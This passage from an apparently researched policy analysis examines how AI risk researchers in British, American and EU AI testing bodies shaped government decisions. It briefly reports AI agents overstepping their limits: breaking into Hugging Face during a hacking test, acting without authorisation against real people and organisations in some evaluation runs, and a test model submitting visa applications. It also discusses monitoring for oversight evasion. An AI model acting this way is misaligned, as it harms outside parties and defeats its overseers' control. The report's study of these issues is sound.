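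Irving advised the people drafting the text before the decision, which begins to link his advice to the result. However, he does not say which words he changed, and many governments and companies negotiated the same document. A government would also ask any good specialist to check technical accuracy, whatever their views on catastrophic risk.

His other example is better documented. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they relied on the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

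Ministers used something specific from the finding. The evaluation also gave Britain some standing abroad. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said it had made other countries eager to learn from the institute, and she planned to work on AI security with countries including France, Germany and Canada.

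Still, an open letter takes a government very little effort. Anthropic had also announced the model's abilities itself, so ministers would probably have sent a warning without the institute, though a vaguer one. The Mythos case is a good example of researchers supplying expertise, since an equally skilled evaluator who thought talk of human extinction was nonsense would have obtained the same result.

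### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham's warning about loss of control is harder to explain as a supply of expertise, because it concerned the danger that AI risk researchers had written about for years. On Monday 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point". He meant recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also had the institute publish the four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, dated 29 November.

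Burnham read several passages aloud, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes them. Inc. Russia gives a fuller account of the rest. A comparison with the 10 Downing Street statement shows where he followed the directors and where he went further.

| Subject | The directors' letter | Burnham and Downing Street |
|---|---|---|
| AI that builds its successors | "Highly uncertain" whether it can happen without people | The world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" |
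| Human control | Capabilities could outpace it, though the directors "remain highly uncertain" | Burnham read this sentence out with its caveat; his office made human control the core principle |
| What might slow progress | Shortages of computing power and new data; models' trouble with ambiguous results | No mention |
| Remedy | Draft voluntary standards for companies | Standards "for discussion", and a G20 agreement with four guardrails |

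The directors and Burnham's office differed mainly in confidence. The directors described a possibility and gave reasons why it might not arrive soon, while Burnham's office presented a danger that was already close. Reports differ on the source of the claim that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters, in the report that The Straits Times carried, attributes the words to the letter, while Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributes them to Burnham.

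The directors and Burnham were close on substance. The directors wrote that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what the models can do. They also wrote that companies set their own limits on acceptable danger, and that outsiders often cannot check whether the companies keep to them. Two of Burnham's guardrails address these points. One is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and the other is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them.

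The letter drew on three years of the institute's own tests, but for the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, the directors relied heavily on figures from the companies. Anthropic had told them, for instance, that its Claude models led 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth in January. The directors acknowledged that much of this was the developers' own assessment. On AI self-improvement, then, the institute acted partly as a trusted interpreter of the companies' claims.

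Downing Street said in the same statement that the Budget had provided "another £500 million" for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government gave no figure for testing alone. The sum is more than seven times the institute's annual budget, so most of it seems likely to go to cyber defence. Until the government publishes a breakdown, the £500 million is weak evidence about the institute's influence.

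### How much of the warning came from the institute?

Burnham's office credited "the leaders of AI labs" as well as the institute for his view of the danger. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. Amodei had published an essay that month calling for risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham's guardrails on transparency and independent checks could have come from that essay. He also told MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and he praised Narayan for raising everyone's understanding of the subject.

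Events pushed in the same direction, and almost any prime minister would have had to say something about AI when Burnham spoke. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a later cyber evaluation that the institute's staff ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the week before Burnham spoke, an attack that he believed was AI-enabled forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

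The letter's timing is also suspicious, since a document dated Sunday can hardly have produced a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 by Monday. Either the directors were writing down advice they had already given in person, or Downing Street wanted an expert document to publish with an announcement it had already prepared. Boswell's term for the second is substantiating use. Both may well be true, since a prime minister can be persuaded in conversation and then ask for something in writing.

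The institute supplied at least one test result that nobody else could. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyber test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours without human help, the first time the institute used the test. The network had no human defenders, and the model's usual safeguards were off. The institute published the result on the Tuesday, but Burnham had received it before his statement, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

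Its longer series of measurements gave him similar evidence. In late 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These findings are strong evidence about hacking but bear only indirectly on self-improvement, the subject of his main warning.

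The American government offers a rough comparison, because it faced many of the same incidents. Donald Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain may have responded differently partly because an institute had been explaining loss of control to its ministers for three years. The difference may equally reflect the two countries' interests. The largest developers are American, and even London-based DeepMind belongs to Google, so Britain would lose less than America if they slowed down.

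The institute probably affected what Burnham said more than when he said it. Without it, he would likely still have spoken about cyberattacks, and Amodei might have told him about self-improvement. But a prime minister has reason to be wary of what a chief executive says about his own products, and the directors could tell Burnham how much of it to believe.

### What did not change

In 2024 Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later Ritchie was still urging the government to keep that promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. No frontier AI bill had appeared by September 2026. The only bill in Downing Street's statement of 30 November was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make Britain harder to attack by tightening rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The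 statement describes no duties in the bill for companies that train frontier models.

The institute does not appear to have publicly recommended a law, so it would be unfair to count this as rejected advice. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that the institute was careful to present its first report on AI trends, published in 2025, as evidence rather than policy recommendations. The institute's staff may have argued for legislation in private, but if so, they have not yet succeeded.

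Some members of Parliament have pressed the government harder than the institute has. After the Hugging Face incident, a committee chair asked the government in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In other correspondence on the UK Parliament website, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that a meeting with the institute it had requested in July went unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute then proposed a date when members were away. The institute has access to ministers, but it seems to have put less effort into engaging with the legislators who would have to pass a frontier AI law.

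Without a law, the institute can test only what companies choose to share with it. This became a public problem in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute said Anthropic had stated that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. Later that month the journalist Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that OpenAI would also withhold a new model and that Anthropic was declining to share one for the second time in a month.

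The decision may not have been the companies' own. The White House had reportedly asked both to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

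The institute had evidently regained access to OpenAI's models by the end of November, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The episode still matters for judging the institute's influence, because ministers listen to it largely for knowledge of frontier models that they cannot get elsewhere. The US government or a few companies could cut off the access that this knowledge depends on without breaking any British law.

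### The six tests

| Test | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Met | A budget, staff and published findings, plus Leung's direct line to the Prime Minister until September 2026 |
| Origin of the appointment | Partly met | Hogarth's views were public when Sunak chose him, but most recruits also had scarce skills |
| Costly advice | No evidence | The institute publishes findings and keeps any recommendations private |
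| Trace | Partly met | Ministers used the Mythos finding and the November letter, but others offered similar warnings |
| Survival | Met | The institute and its research on loss of control outlasted Sunak and Starmer |
| Successor | Partly met | De Zoete acts on the concern, but he helped found the institute and may have held it already |

The mark for survival is slightly generous, since the institute dropped its work on bias and Leung's post as adviser may stay empty or go to someone with other interests. The mark stands because the research that AI risk researchers cared about most continued through two changes of prime minister and the abolition of the institute's parent department.

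Access alone explains this record poorly, since it should have faded when Sunak left. Demand for expertise explains it best, because ministers wanted to know what frontier models could do and kept the people who could tell them. Influence is most plausible as an explanation for the attention Burnham gave to AI self-improvement and for the research on control and alignment, which a government interested only in hacking and weapons would probably not have funded. If he turns the institute's draft standards into legal duties for AI companies, the case for influence will be much stronger.

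## What happened to AI risk researchers appointed in the United States?

Two AI risk researchers have received prominent posts at the American government's testing institute. Paul Christiano joined in 2024 under President Biden and apparently still worked there in September 2026, after the Trump administration changed the institute's name and purpose. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director in April 2026, but he lost the job within days. Some of the institute's work in 2024 reflects the concerns of AI risk researchers, but there is little public evidence that either man changed a government decision.

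### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano would have been a strong candidate even for an employer with no interest in catastrophic risk. At OpenAI he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. The technique helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots, and most of the industry adopted it. Christiano also started a project to have outsiders test frontier models, which later became the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In early 2023 the project tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and found that it could not.

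His views on the danger were just as public. In an April 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He called these numbers best guesses and did not claim to have derived them from a model. Later that year he supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards and promises to pause if it cannot provide those safeguards.

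NIST mentioned none of this when it described his duties, and said his tests would focus on "capabilities of national security concern". An equally skilled sceptic could have taken the job as described.

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced the appointment and reportedly made the choice herself. Of the seven leaders named in the Commerce Department's notice, Christiano was the only one known for research on catastrophic AI risk. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had worked on AI standards at NIST, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a political philosopher at Stanford. Raimondo called the new appointees "the best in their fields" but did not publicly cite Christiano's views on AI risk as a reason for his appointment.

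### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, a month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, a view that gives great weight to humanity's distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

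VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge of the situation. It did not identify them as NIST employees or estimate how many people had threatened to leave, so the story might reflect the complaints of only two or three unhappy colleagues. It also did not include a response from Christiano, Raimondo or Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director.

Some friction is plausible, though. NIST scientists specialise in careful measurement, and the institute was asking them to measure dangers that might not exist yet. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties had already criticised NIST for failing to announce a competitive process for its planned AI safety research grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. An unusually quick appointment from the same circles would have looked like a repeat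 of the same problem.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, understood the scientists' apprehension and told VentureBeat that Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would make NIST lose its best people. But he also said the tight deadlines in Biden's executive order made fast hiring necessary. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That seems overstated, since Christiano trained in mathematics and computer science. His relevant skill was testing models, and the institute would still have needed other people who understood weapons.

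Raimondo appointed the researcher anyway. If the threats to resign were real, she risked losing staff to get him, which suggests that she valued him highly, whether for his skill or his views. No resignation over the appointment appears to have become public, so the episode is better evidence of effective altruism's poor reputation in Washington at the time than of a serious split inside NIST.

### What the institute produced under Biden

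Kelly's institute had few staff and little money. On the day of VentureBeat's report, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced up to $10 million to establish it. Its main products in 2024 were draft guidance, agreements with two companies and joint tests with UK AISI.

The draft guidance, published in July, most clearly resembles Christiano's earlier work. It recommended that developers estimate what a model could do before building it, decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and check that the risk was under control before release. This is close to the reasoning behind responsible scaling policies. Christiano had been in his post for three months, and contributing guidance was part of his job. But sixteen companies had accepted a similar approach at the Seoul summit in May, so the institute could have taken the idea from many people. The draft was also voluntary and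 dealt with people misusing models rather than models acting against their operators.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Any testing body would have wanted this access, whatever its staff thought about catastrophic risks from AI. UK AISI was already testing some models before release, and the agreements helped the US institute do the same.

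The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. They measured whether the models could help with biological research, hacking, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tested how easily users could get around the safeguards. A security agency would have asked about biology and hacking without prompting from AI risk researchers. Testing AI development is more distinctive of those researchers, because one reason to do it is the fear of recursive self-improvement. But the tests also covered ordinary programming, which matters to hackers and employers too, so they do not prove that this fear was the motive.

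The same concern appeared higher up in the government in October 2024, when Biden signed a national security memorandum directing the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Few officials outside AI risk circles had asked for such tests two years earlier. The memorandum is probably the best evidence that the researchers' ideas had reached American policy, though no public document connects its wording to Christiano.

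In October 2023, Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined the AI models of greatest concern partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. Raimondo named Christiano to his government post more than five months later, so the post could not have influenced that definition, though his earlier public arguments may have.

### From AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended a requirement for companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The institute survived, although no law specifically protected it. Kelly left in February and later joined Anthropic.

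When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June, Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, presented the change as a break with Biden's approach. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). This was mostly rhetoric, since the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The new mandate, which emphasized industry and demonstrable risks, mattered more.

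CAISI continued to test models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and reported that DeepSeek's were weaker and less secure. The administration already wanted to promote American AI over Chinese AI, so CAISI's expertise served an existing aim. By July 2026 CAISI was working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters. At least on paper, it had access to more companies than under Biden.

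Official documents also still showed some interest in the risk of losing control of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed CAISI as a partner in research on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The government did not set rules for developers alongside that research.

CAISI was too small to do all of this well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (November 2025) described the government's AI teams, including CAISI, as typically small and overextended. Frontier companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers, and the government would have to borrow such people in a crisis. If so, officials had a practical reason to keep anyone who could test a frontier model, even someone whose opinions they disliked.

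This may be why Christiano stayed. The evidence suggests that he remained at the institute, where he had been head of AI safety, after the government dropped "safety" from its name. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, the foundation described his work at CAISI in the present tense and wrote that his government experience spanned two administrations. It is unclear how much authority he still had. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and Christiano also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Unless he keeps out of CAISI's work on OpenAI, he now has a role both in testing the company's models and in overseeing the company.

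### Collin Burns

Burns is clearly an AI risk researcher. At OpenAI he led a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model supervises the training of a larger one. The small model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the study, the larger model could outperform its supervisor, but simple methods did not bring out its full capabilities. Burns then joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited by Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk.

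Accounts of what happened in April 2026 differ. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. An earlier version of the article described Burns as leaving CAISI, implying that he had already started.

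*The Washington Post* reported more bluntly, in Hansen's summary, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press later wrote that the government had hired and then fired him within days. In every account, the administration chose an AI risk researcher for its top testing job and reversed the decision almost immediately.

The reported reason is plausible because Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the two sides went to court. Putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing models from Anthropic and its competitors would have been awkward for the White House, whatever officials there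 thought about AI takeover.

It seems more likely that the Commerce Department had decided Burns's skill mattered more than his former employer, and that the White House disagreed, than that the White House discovered the connection only after the choice. Burns's employer was public, and the department presumably knew it. Such a disagreement would fit later reports of poor coordination between the two. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI at around the same time: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

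Hostility to Burns's views may still have contributed, although none of the reports gives those views as the reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. People who believed this would have seen a job at Anthropic as a sign of unwelcome opinions as well as a conflict of interest.

The tie to Anthropic was more likely the main reason for Burns's removal than Burns's views on AI risk. If the administration had been removing people for such views, Christiano would have been an obvious target, because he had published alarming estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Yet he appears to have kept his job. He had also been a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but that formal link had ended two years earlier, and he did not run the institute. The prominence of the director's job probably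 made Burns's tie to Anthropic more of a problem.

Despite its objection to Anthropic, the administration was willing to use the company's technology. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model. But the government was not willing to have a former Anthropic employee lead the evaluation of AI models. This is a real obstacle for AI risk researchers, because many of those who know how to test frontier models learned it at a handful of companies, and a dispute with one company can disqualify a good share of the candidates.

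### Chris Fall, Arvind Raman and an empty post

Fall had a more conventional career. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent several years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He was already advising the deputy commerce secretary when he took over CAISI, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had experience running scientific organisations but no known record of research on AI risk.

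Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no reason. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). But when the department announced Fall as the "next Director" in April, it mentioned no time limit and credited him with the leadership needed to keep America ahead in testing frontier AI. The official may have been describing a private understanding, or trying to make the resignation look planned.

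Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had run NIST for only three weeks. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. By 8 November it still had not, and Raman was doing both jobs, the Associated Press reported.

The institute was losing influence in other ways. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Publication is especially important for a body without legal powers, because outsiders cannot act on test results they haven't seen. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials, so it is unclear whether Christiano is among them.

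Some critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Other people thought that officials closer to the President could gain prominence and perhaps money. Either could happen, but it would be difficult to tell which if the institute no longer published.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wanted a law that would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, according to Hansen. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Such a law would protect CAISI from being renamed again, but it would not require anyone to hire AI risk researchers.

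### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has much more direct access to the President than the institute ever had, but none of its four leaders is an AI risk researcher.

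| Leader | Main government post | Earlier career | Task on the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Wall Street lawyer, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor | Chairs the force and helps run the group on the White House accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Lawyer, Senate counsel, solicitor general of Virginia | Law enforcement and responsibility |
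| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon | Chief business officer of Uber | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |

The information on careers is mainly from Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and the division of tasks is from CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, as reported in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He has rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

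Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, with Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. None of them had done research on AI risk. The force may consult AI risk researchers privately, or hear from them through the institute's staff, but it has not publicly named one as an adviser.

Even so, the task force is looking into a problem these researchers raised long ago. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*; the others are cybersecurity and biosecurity. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks, who co-chairs the council, would lead the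 study.

A researcher who worries about AI takeover is an unlikely member of the council. When it had 13 members, PC Gamer's *Trump appoints Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg* described it as more business-oriented than earlier councils, which had drawn more on academics. Several members lead or have founded companies that build AI models or sell the chips to run them. They know the technology well, but they would bear much of the cost if the report recommended strict controls.

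Recent incidents probably explain the focus on model control better than any adviser's influence does. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that week that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such events. Officials could conclude from the news that model control matters without reading alignment research.

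*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) noted that the force has no statutory authority. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. They do have legal powers in their main jobs, and Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had formally adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes to examine whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the force would offer real protection or serve as a public relations exercise. His suspicion will look better founded if the 120 days end without a reporting requirement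 or something comparable.

### The six tests

The marks below cover Christiano, Burns and the institute that hired them. The Super Intelligence Force has no marks because it has not publicly appointed an AI risk researcher.

| Test | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Partly met | The institute has a small budget and staff, but it has stopped publishing its findings |
| Origin of the appointment | Partly met | Raimondo chose Christiano when his views were well known, but his official duties called only for skill |
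| Costly advice | No evidence | Neither man's recommendations to the government are public |
| Trace | Partly met | The 2024 draft guidance resembles ideas Christiano had supported, but others had proposed them too |
| Survival | Partly met | The institute outlasted Biden with different tasks |
| Successor | Not met | Fall and Raman had no record of concern about catastrophic risk and have not publicly acted on it |

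The mark for a trace is generous, and a stricter reader could reasonably change it to "no evidence". The institute wrote the guidance itself, so Christiano did not need to persuade a minister or a rival department, and companies could ignore the guidance. The mark for the successor applies to the director's post, since Christiano appears to have kept his own.

The need for expertise best explains the American appointments. Both administrations needed people who could test frontier models, and the Trump administration kept the testing and apparently kept Christiano, even though it disliked the word "safety". Influence is most plausible for 2024, when the institute's guidance and tests reflected some of the researchers' concerns, but the White House had adopted several of those concerns before it hired Christiano. The case for influence is much weaker under Trump. A permanent director who shared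 the researchers' concerns and had permission to publish would be most likely to strengthen it, but the administration had not named any director by early November.

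## What role do AI risk researchers have in the European Union's AI Office?

AI risk researchers' role has a firmer legal basis in the European Union than in Britain or the United States, but most of them work with the AI Office from outside. They helped write the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They also hold at least 11 of the 60 seats on the scientific panel that advises the Office. Career officials run the Office and decide what to do with the advice.

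### Staff posts

When the Commission announced the AI Office's structure in May 2024, it chose Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, to lead the Office. Euronews (2024) reported that the Office would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The plan included a safety department and an adviser on the scientific approach. The AI Act requires neither, so the Commission could define both as it liked or leave them empty.

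The posts of AI safety unit head and lead scientific adviser both stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, when the Commission picked Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Commission first looked for the scientific adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few internal officials would have the credentials and that a poorly qualified adviser would put off technical recruits. They were right about the first point, as the Commission found no suitable internal candidate and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search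 for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

The post was still vacant a year after the Office's launch. According to the job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would lead work on the science of general-purpose AI across the Office, focusing on testing models alongside the safety unit. On 3 August 2026, the day after its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). His work also covers innovation and the adoption of AI.

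Abate is a borderline case. University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of systems whose behaviour involves chance. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will do what its designers specified, and engineers wanted such proofs for aircraft long before AI takeover became a concern. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed that developers should give advanced AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. A strict count of AI risk researchers would leave him out, along with Sioli and Delescluse, who are not known for research on catastrophic risk.

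Some AI risk researchers may work below them, since the Office does not publicise most of its specialists. It is also still growing, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported plans for 40 more contract posts in two of its units. Contract staff receive salaries on EU pay scales and can usually stay for up to six years.

According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has also quietly hired outside specialists, including the testing group METR, to help regulators spot signs that a model might evade human oversight. The procurement records include a warning that loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Contractors have no say in enforcement, but the hiring is unusually direct evidence that the Commission takes this danger seriously enough to pay for help with it.

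### The authors of the Code

The AI Act, in a few lines, requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code explains how to do this. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, but those that refuse must demonstrate it another way.

In 2024 the AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a role that ended when they finished the text. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies and representatives of member states, according to the European Commission. The chairs drafted the text, but the Commission and the member states decided whether to approve it. In *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025)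 described themselves as independent and gave participants until 30 March to send written feedback. They missed the 2 May deadline and published the final version on 10 July 2025.

Three of the four working groups produced the chapter on safety and security.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
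| Governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio, Privitera and Anderljung are clearly AI risk researchers. Bengio had been warning since 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and already chaired the International AI Safety Report, on which Privitera was a lead writer. Anderljung had studied how to regulate dangerous frontier models at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. Rajkumar and Zacherl had worked at the British institute in its early days, which exposed them to concerns about AI risk but does not show that they shared them. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was best known for criticising the political power of technology companies.

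### How outside evaluation survived the drafting

These people's influence is easiest to see in the rules on outside testing, which the Act had left open. The Act requires companies to test their most capable models, but its preamble treats testing by outsiders as just one option. The chairs made outside testing the normal rule.

| Version | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Let independent experts assess risks and safeguards where appropriate |
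| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain an outside assessment of systemic risks before release, unless the model counted as safe enough |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Have qualified outsiders test the model before release, unless it is as safe as a model already assessed or no evaluator can be found |

Industry groups complained that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the draft Code as it stood, and the American government lobbied against the Code that spring. Member states mostly commented in private, so it is hard to say which, if any, opposed the testing requirement. Their representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates national governments, endorsed the Code in August 2025.

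The companies won a narrower role for outside evaluators. Under the third draft, outsiders were to assess systemic risk as a whole, which could have included the company's own reasoning about how much danger was acceptable. Under the final Code, they mainly evaluate the model. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator could also become a loophole, because few organisations can test a frontier model. But the final Code still requires outside evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, although Meta did not.

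The Commission has since come to treat the measure as a legal requirement. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she called such testing an obligation under the AI Act. The Act's articles do not say that outsiders must do the testing. That detail was a drafting choice made by temporary outside experts in the Code, which was published sixteen months before Virkkunen spoke.

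This measure is better evidence of the AI risk researchers' influence than anything on the public record in London or Washington, but it can't be credited to them alone. Schaake chaired the governance group, which was responsible for the measure, and her concern about corporate power gave her separate reasons to distrust companies that assess themselves. Several large developers had also promised the White House in 2023 that independent experts would test their models. Other chairs might well have written a similar rule.

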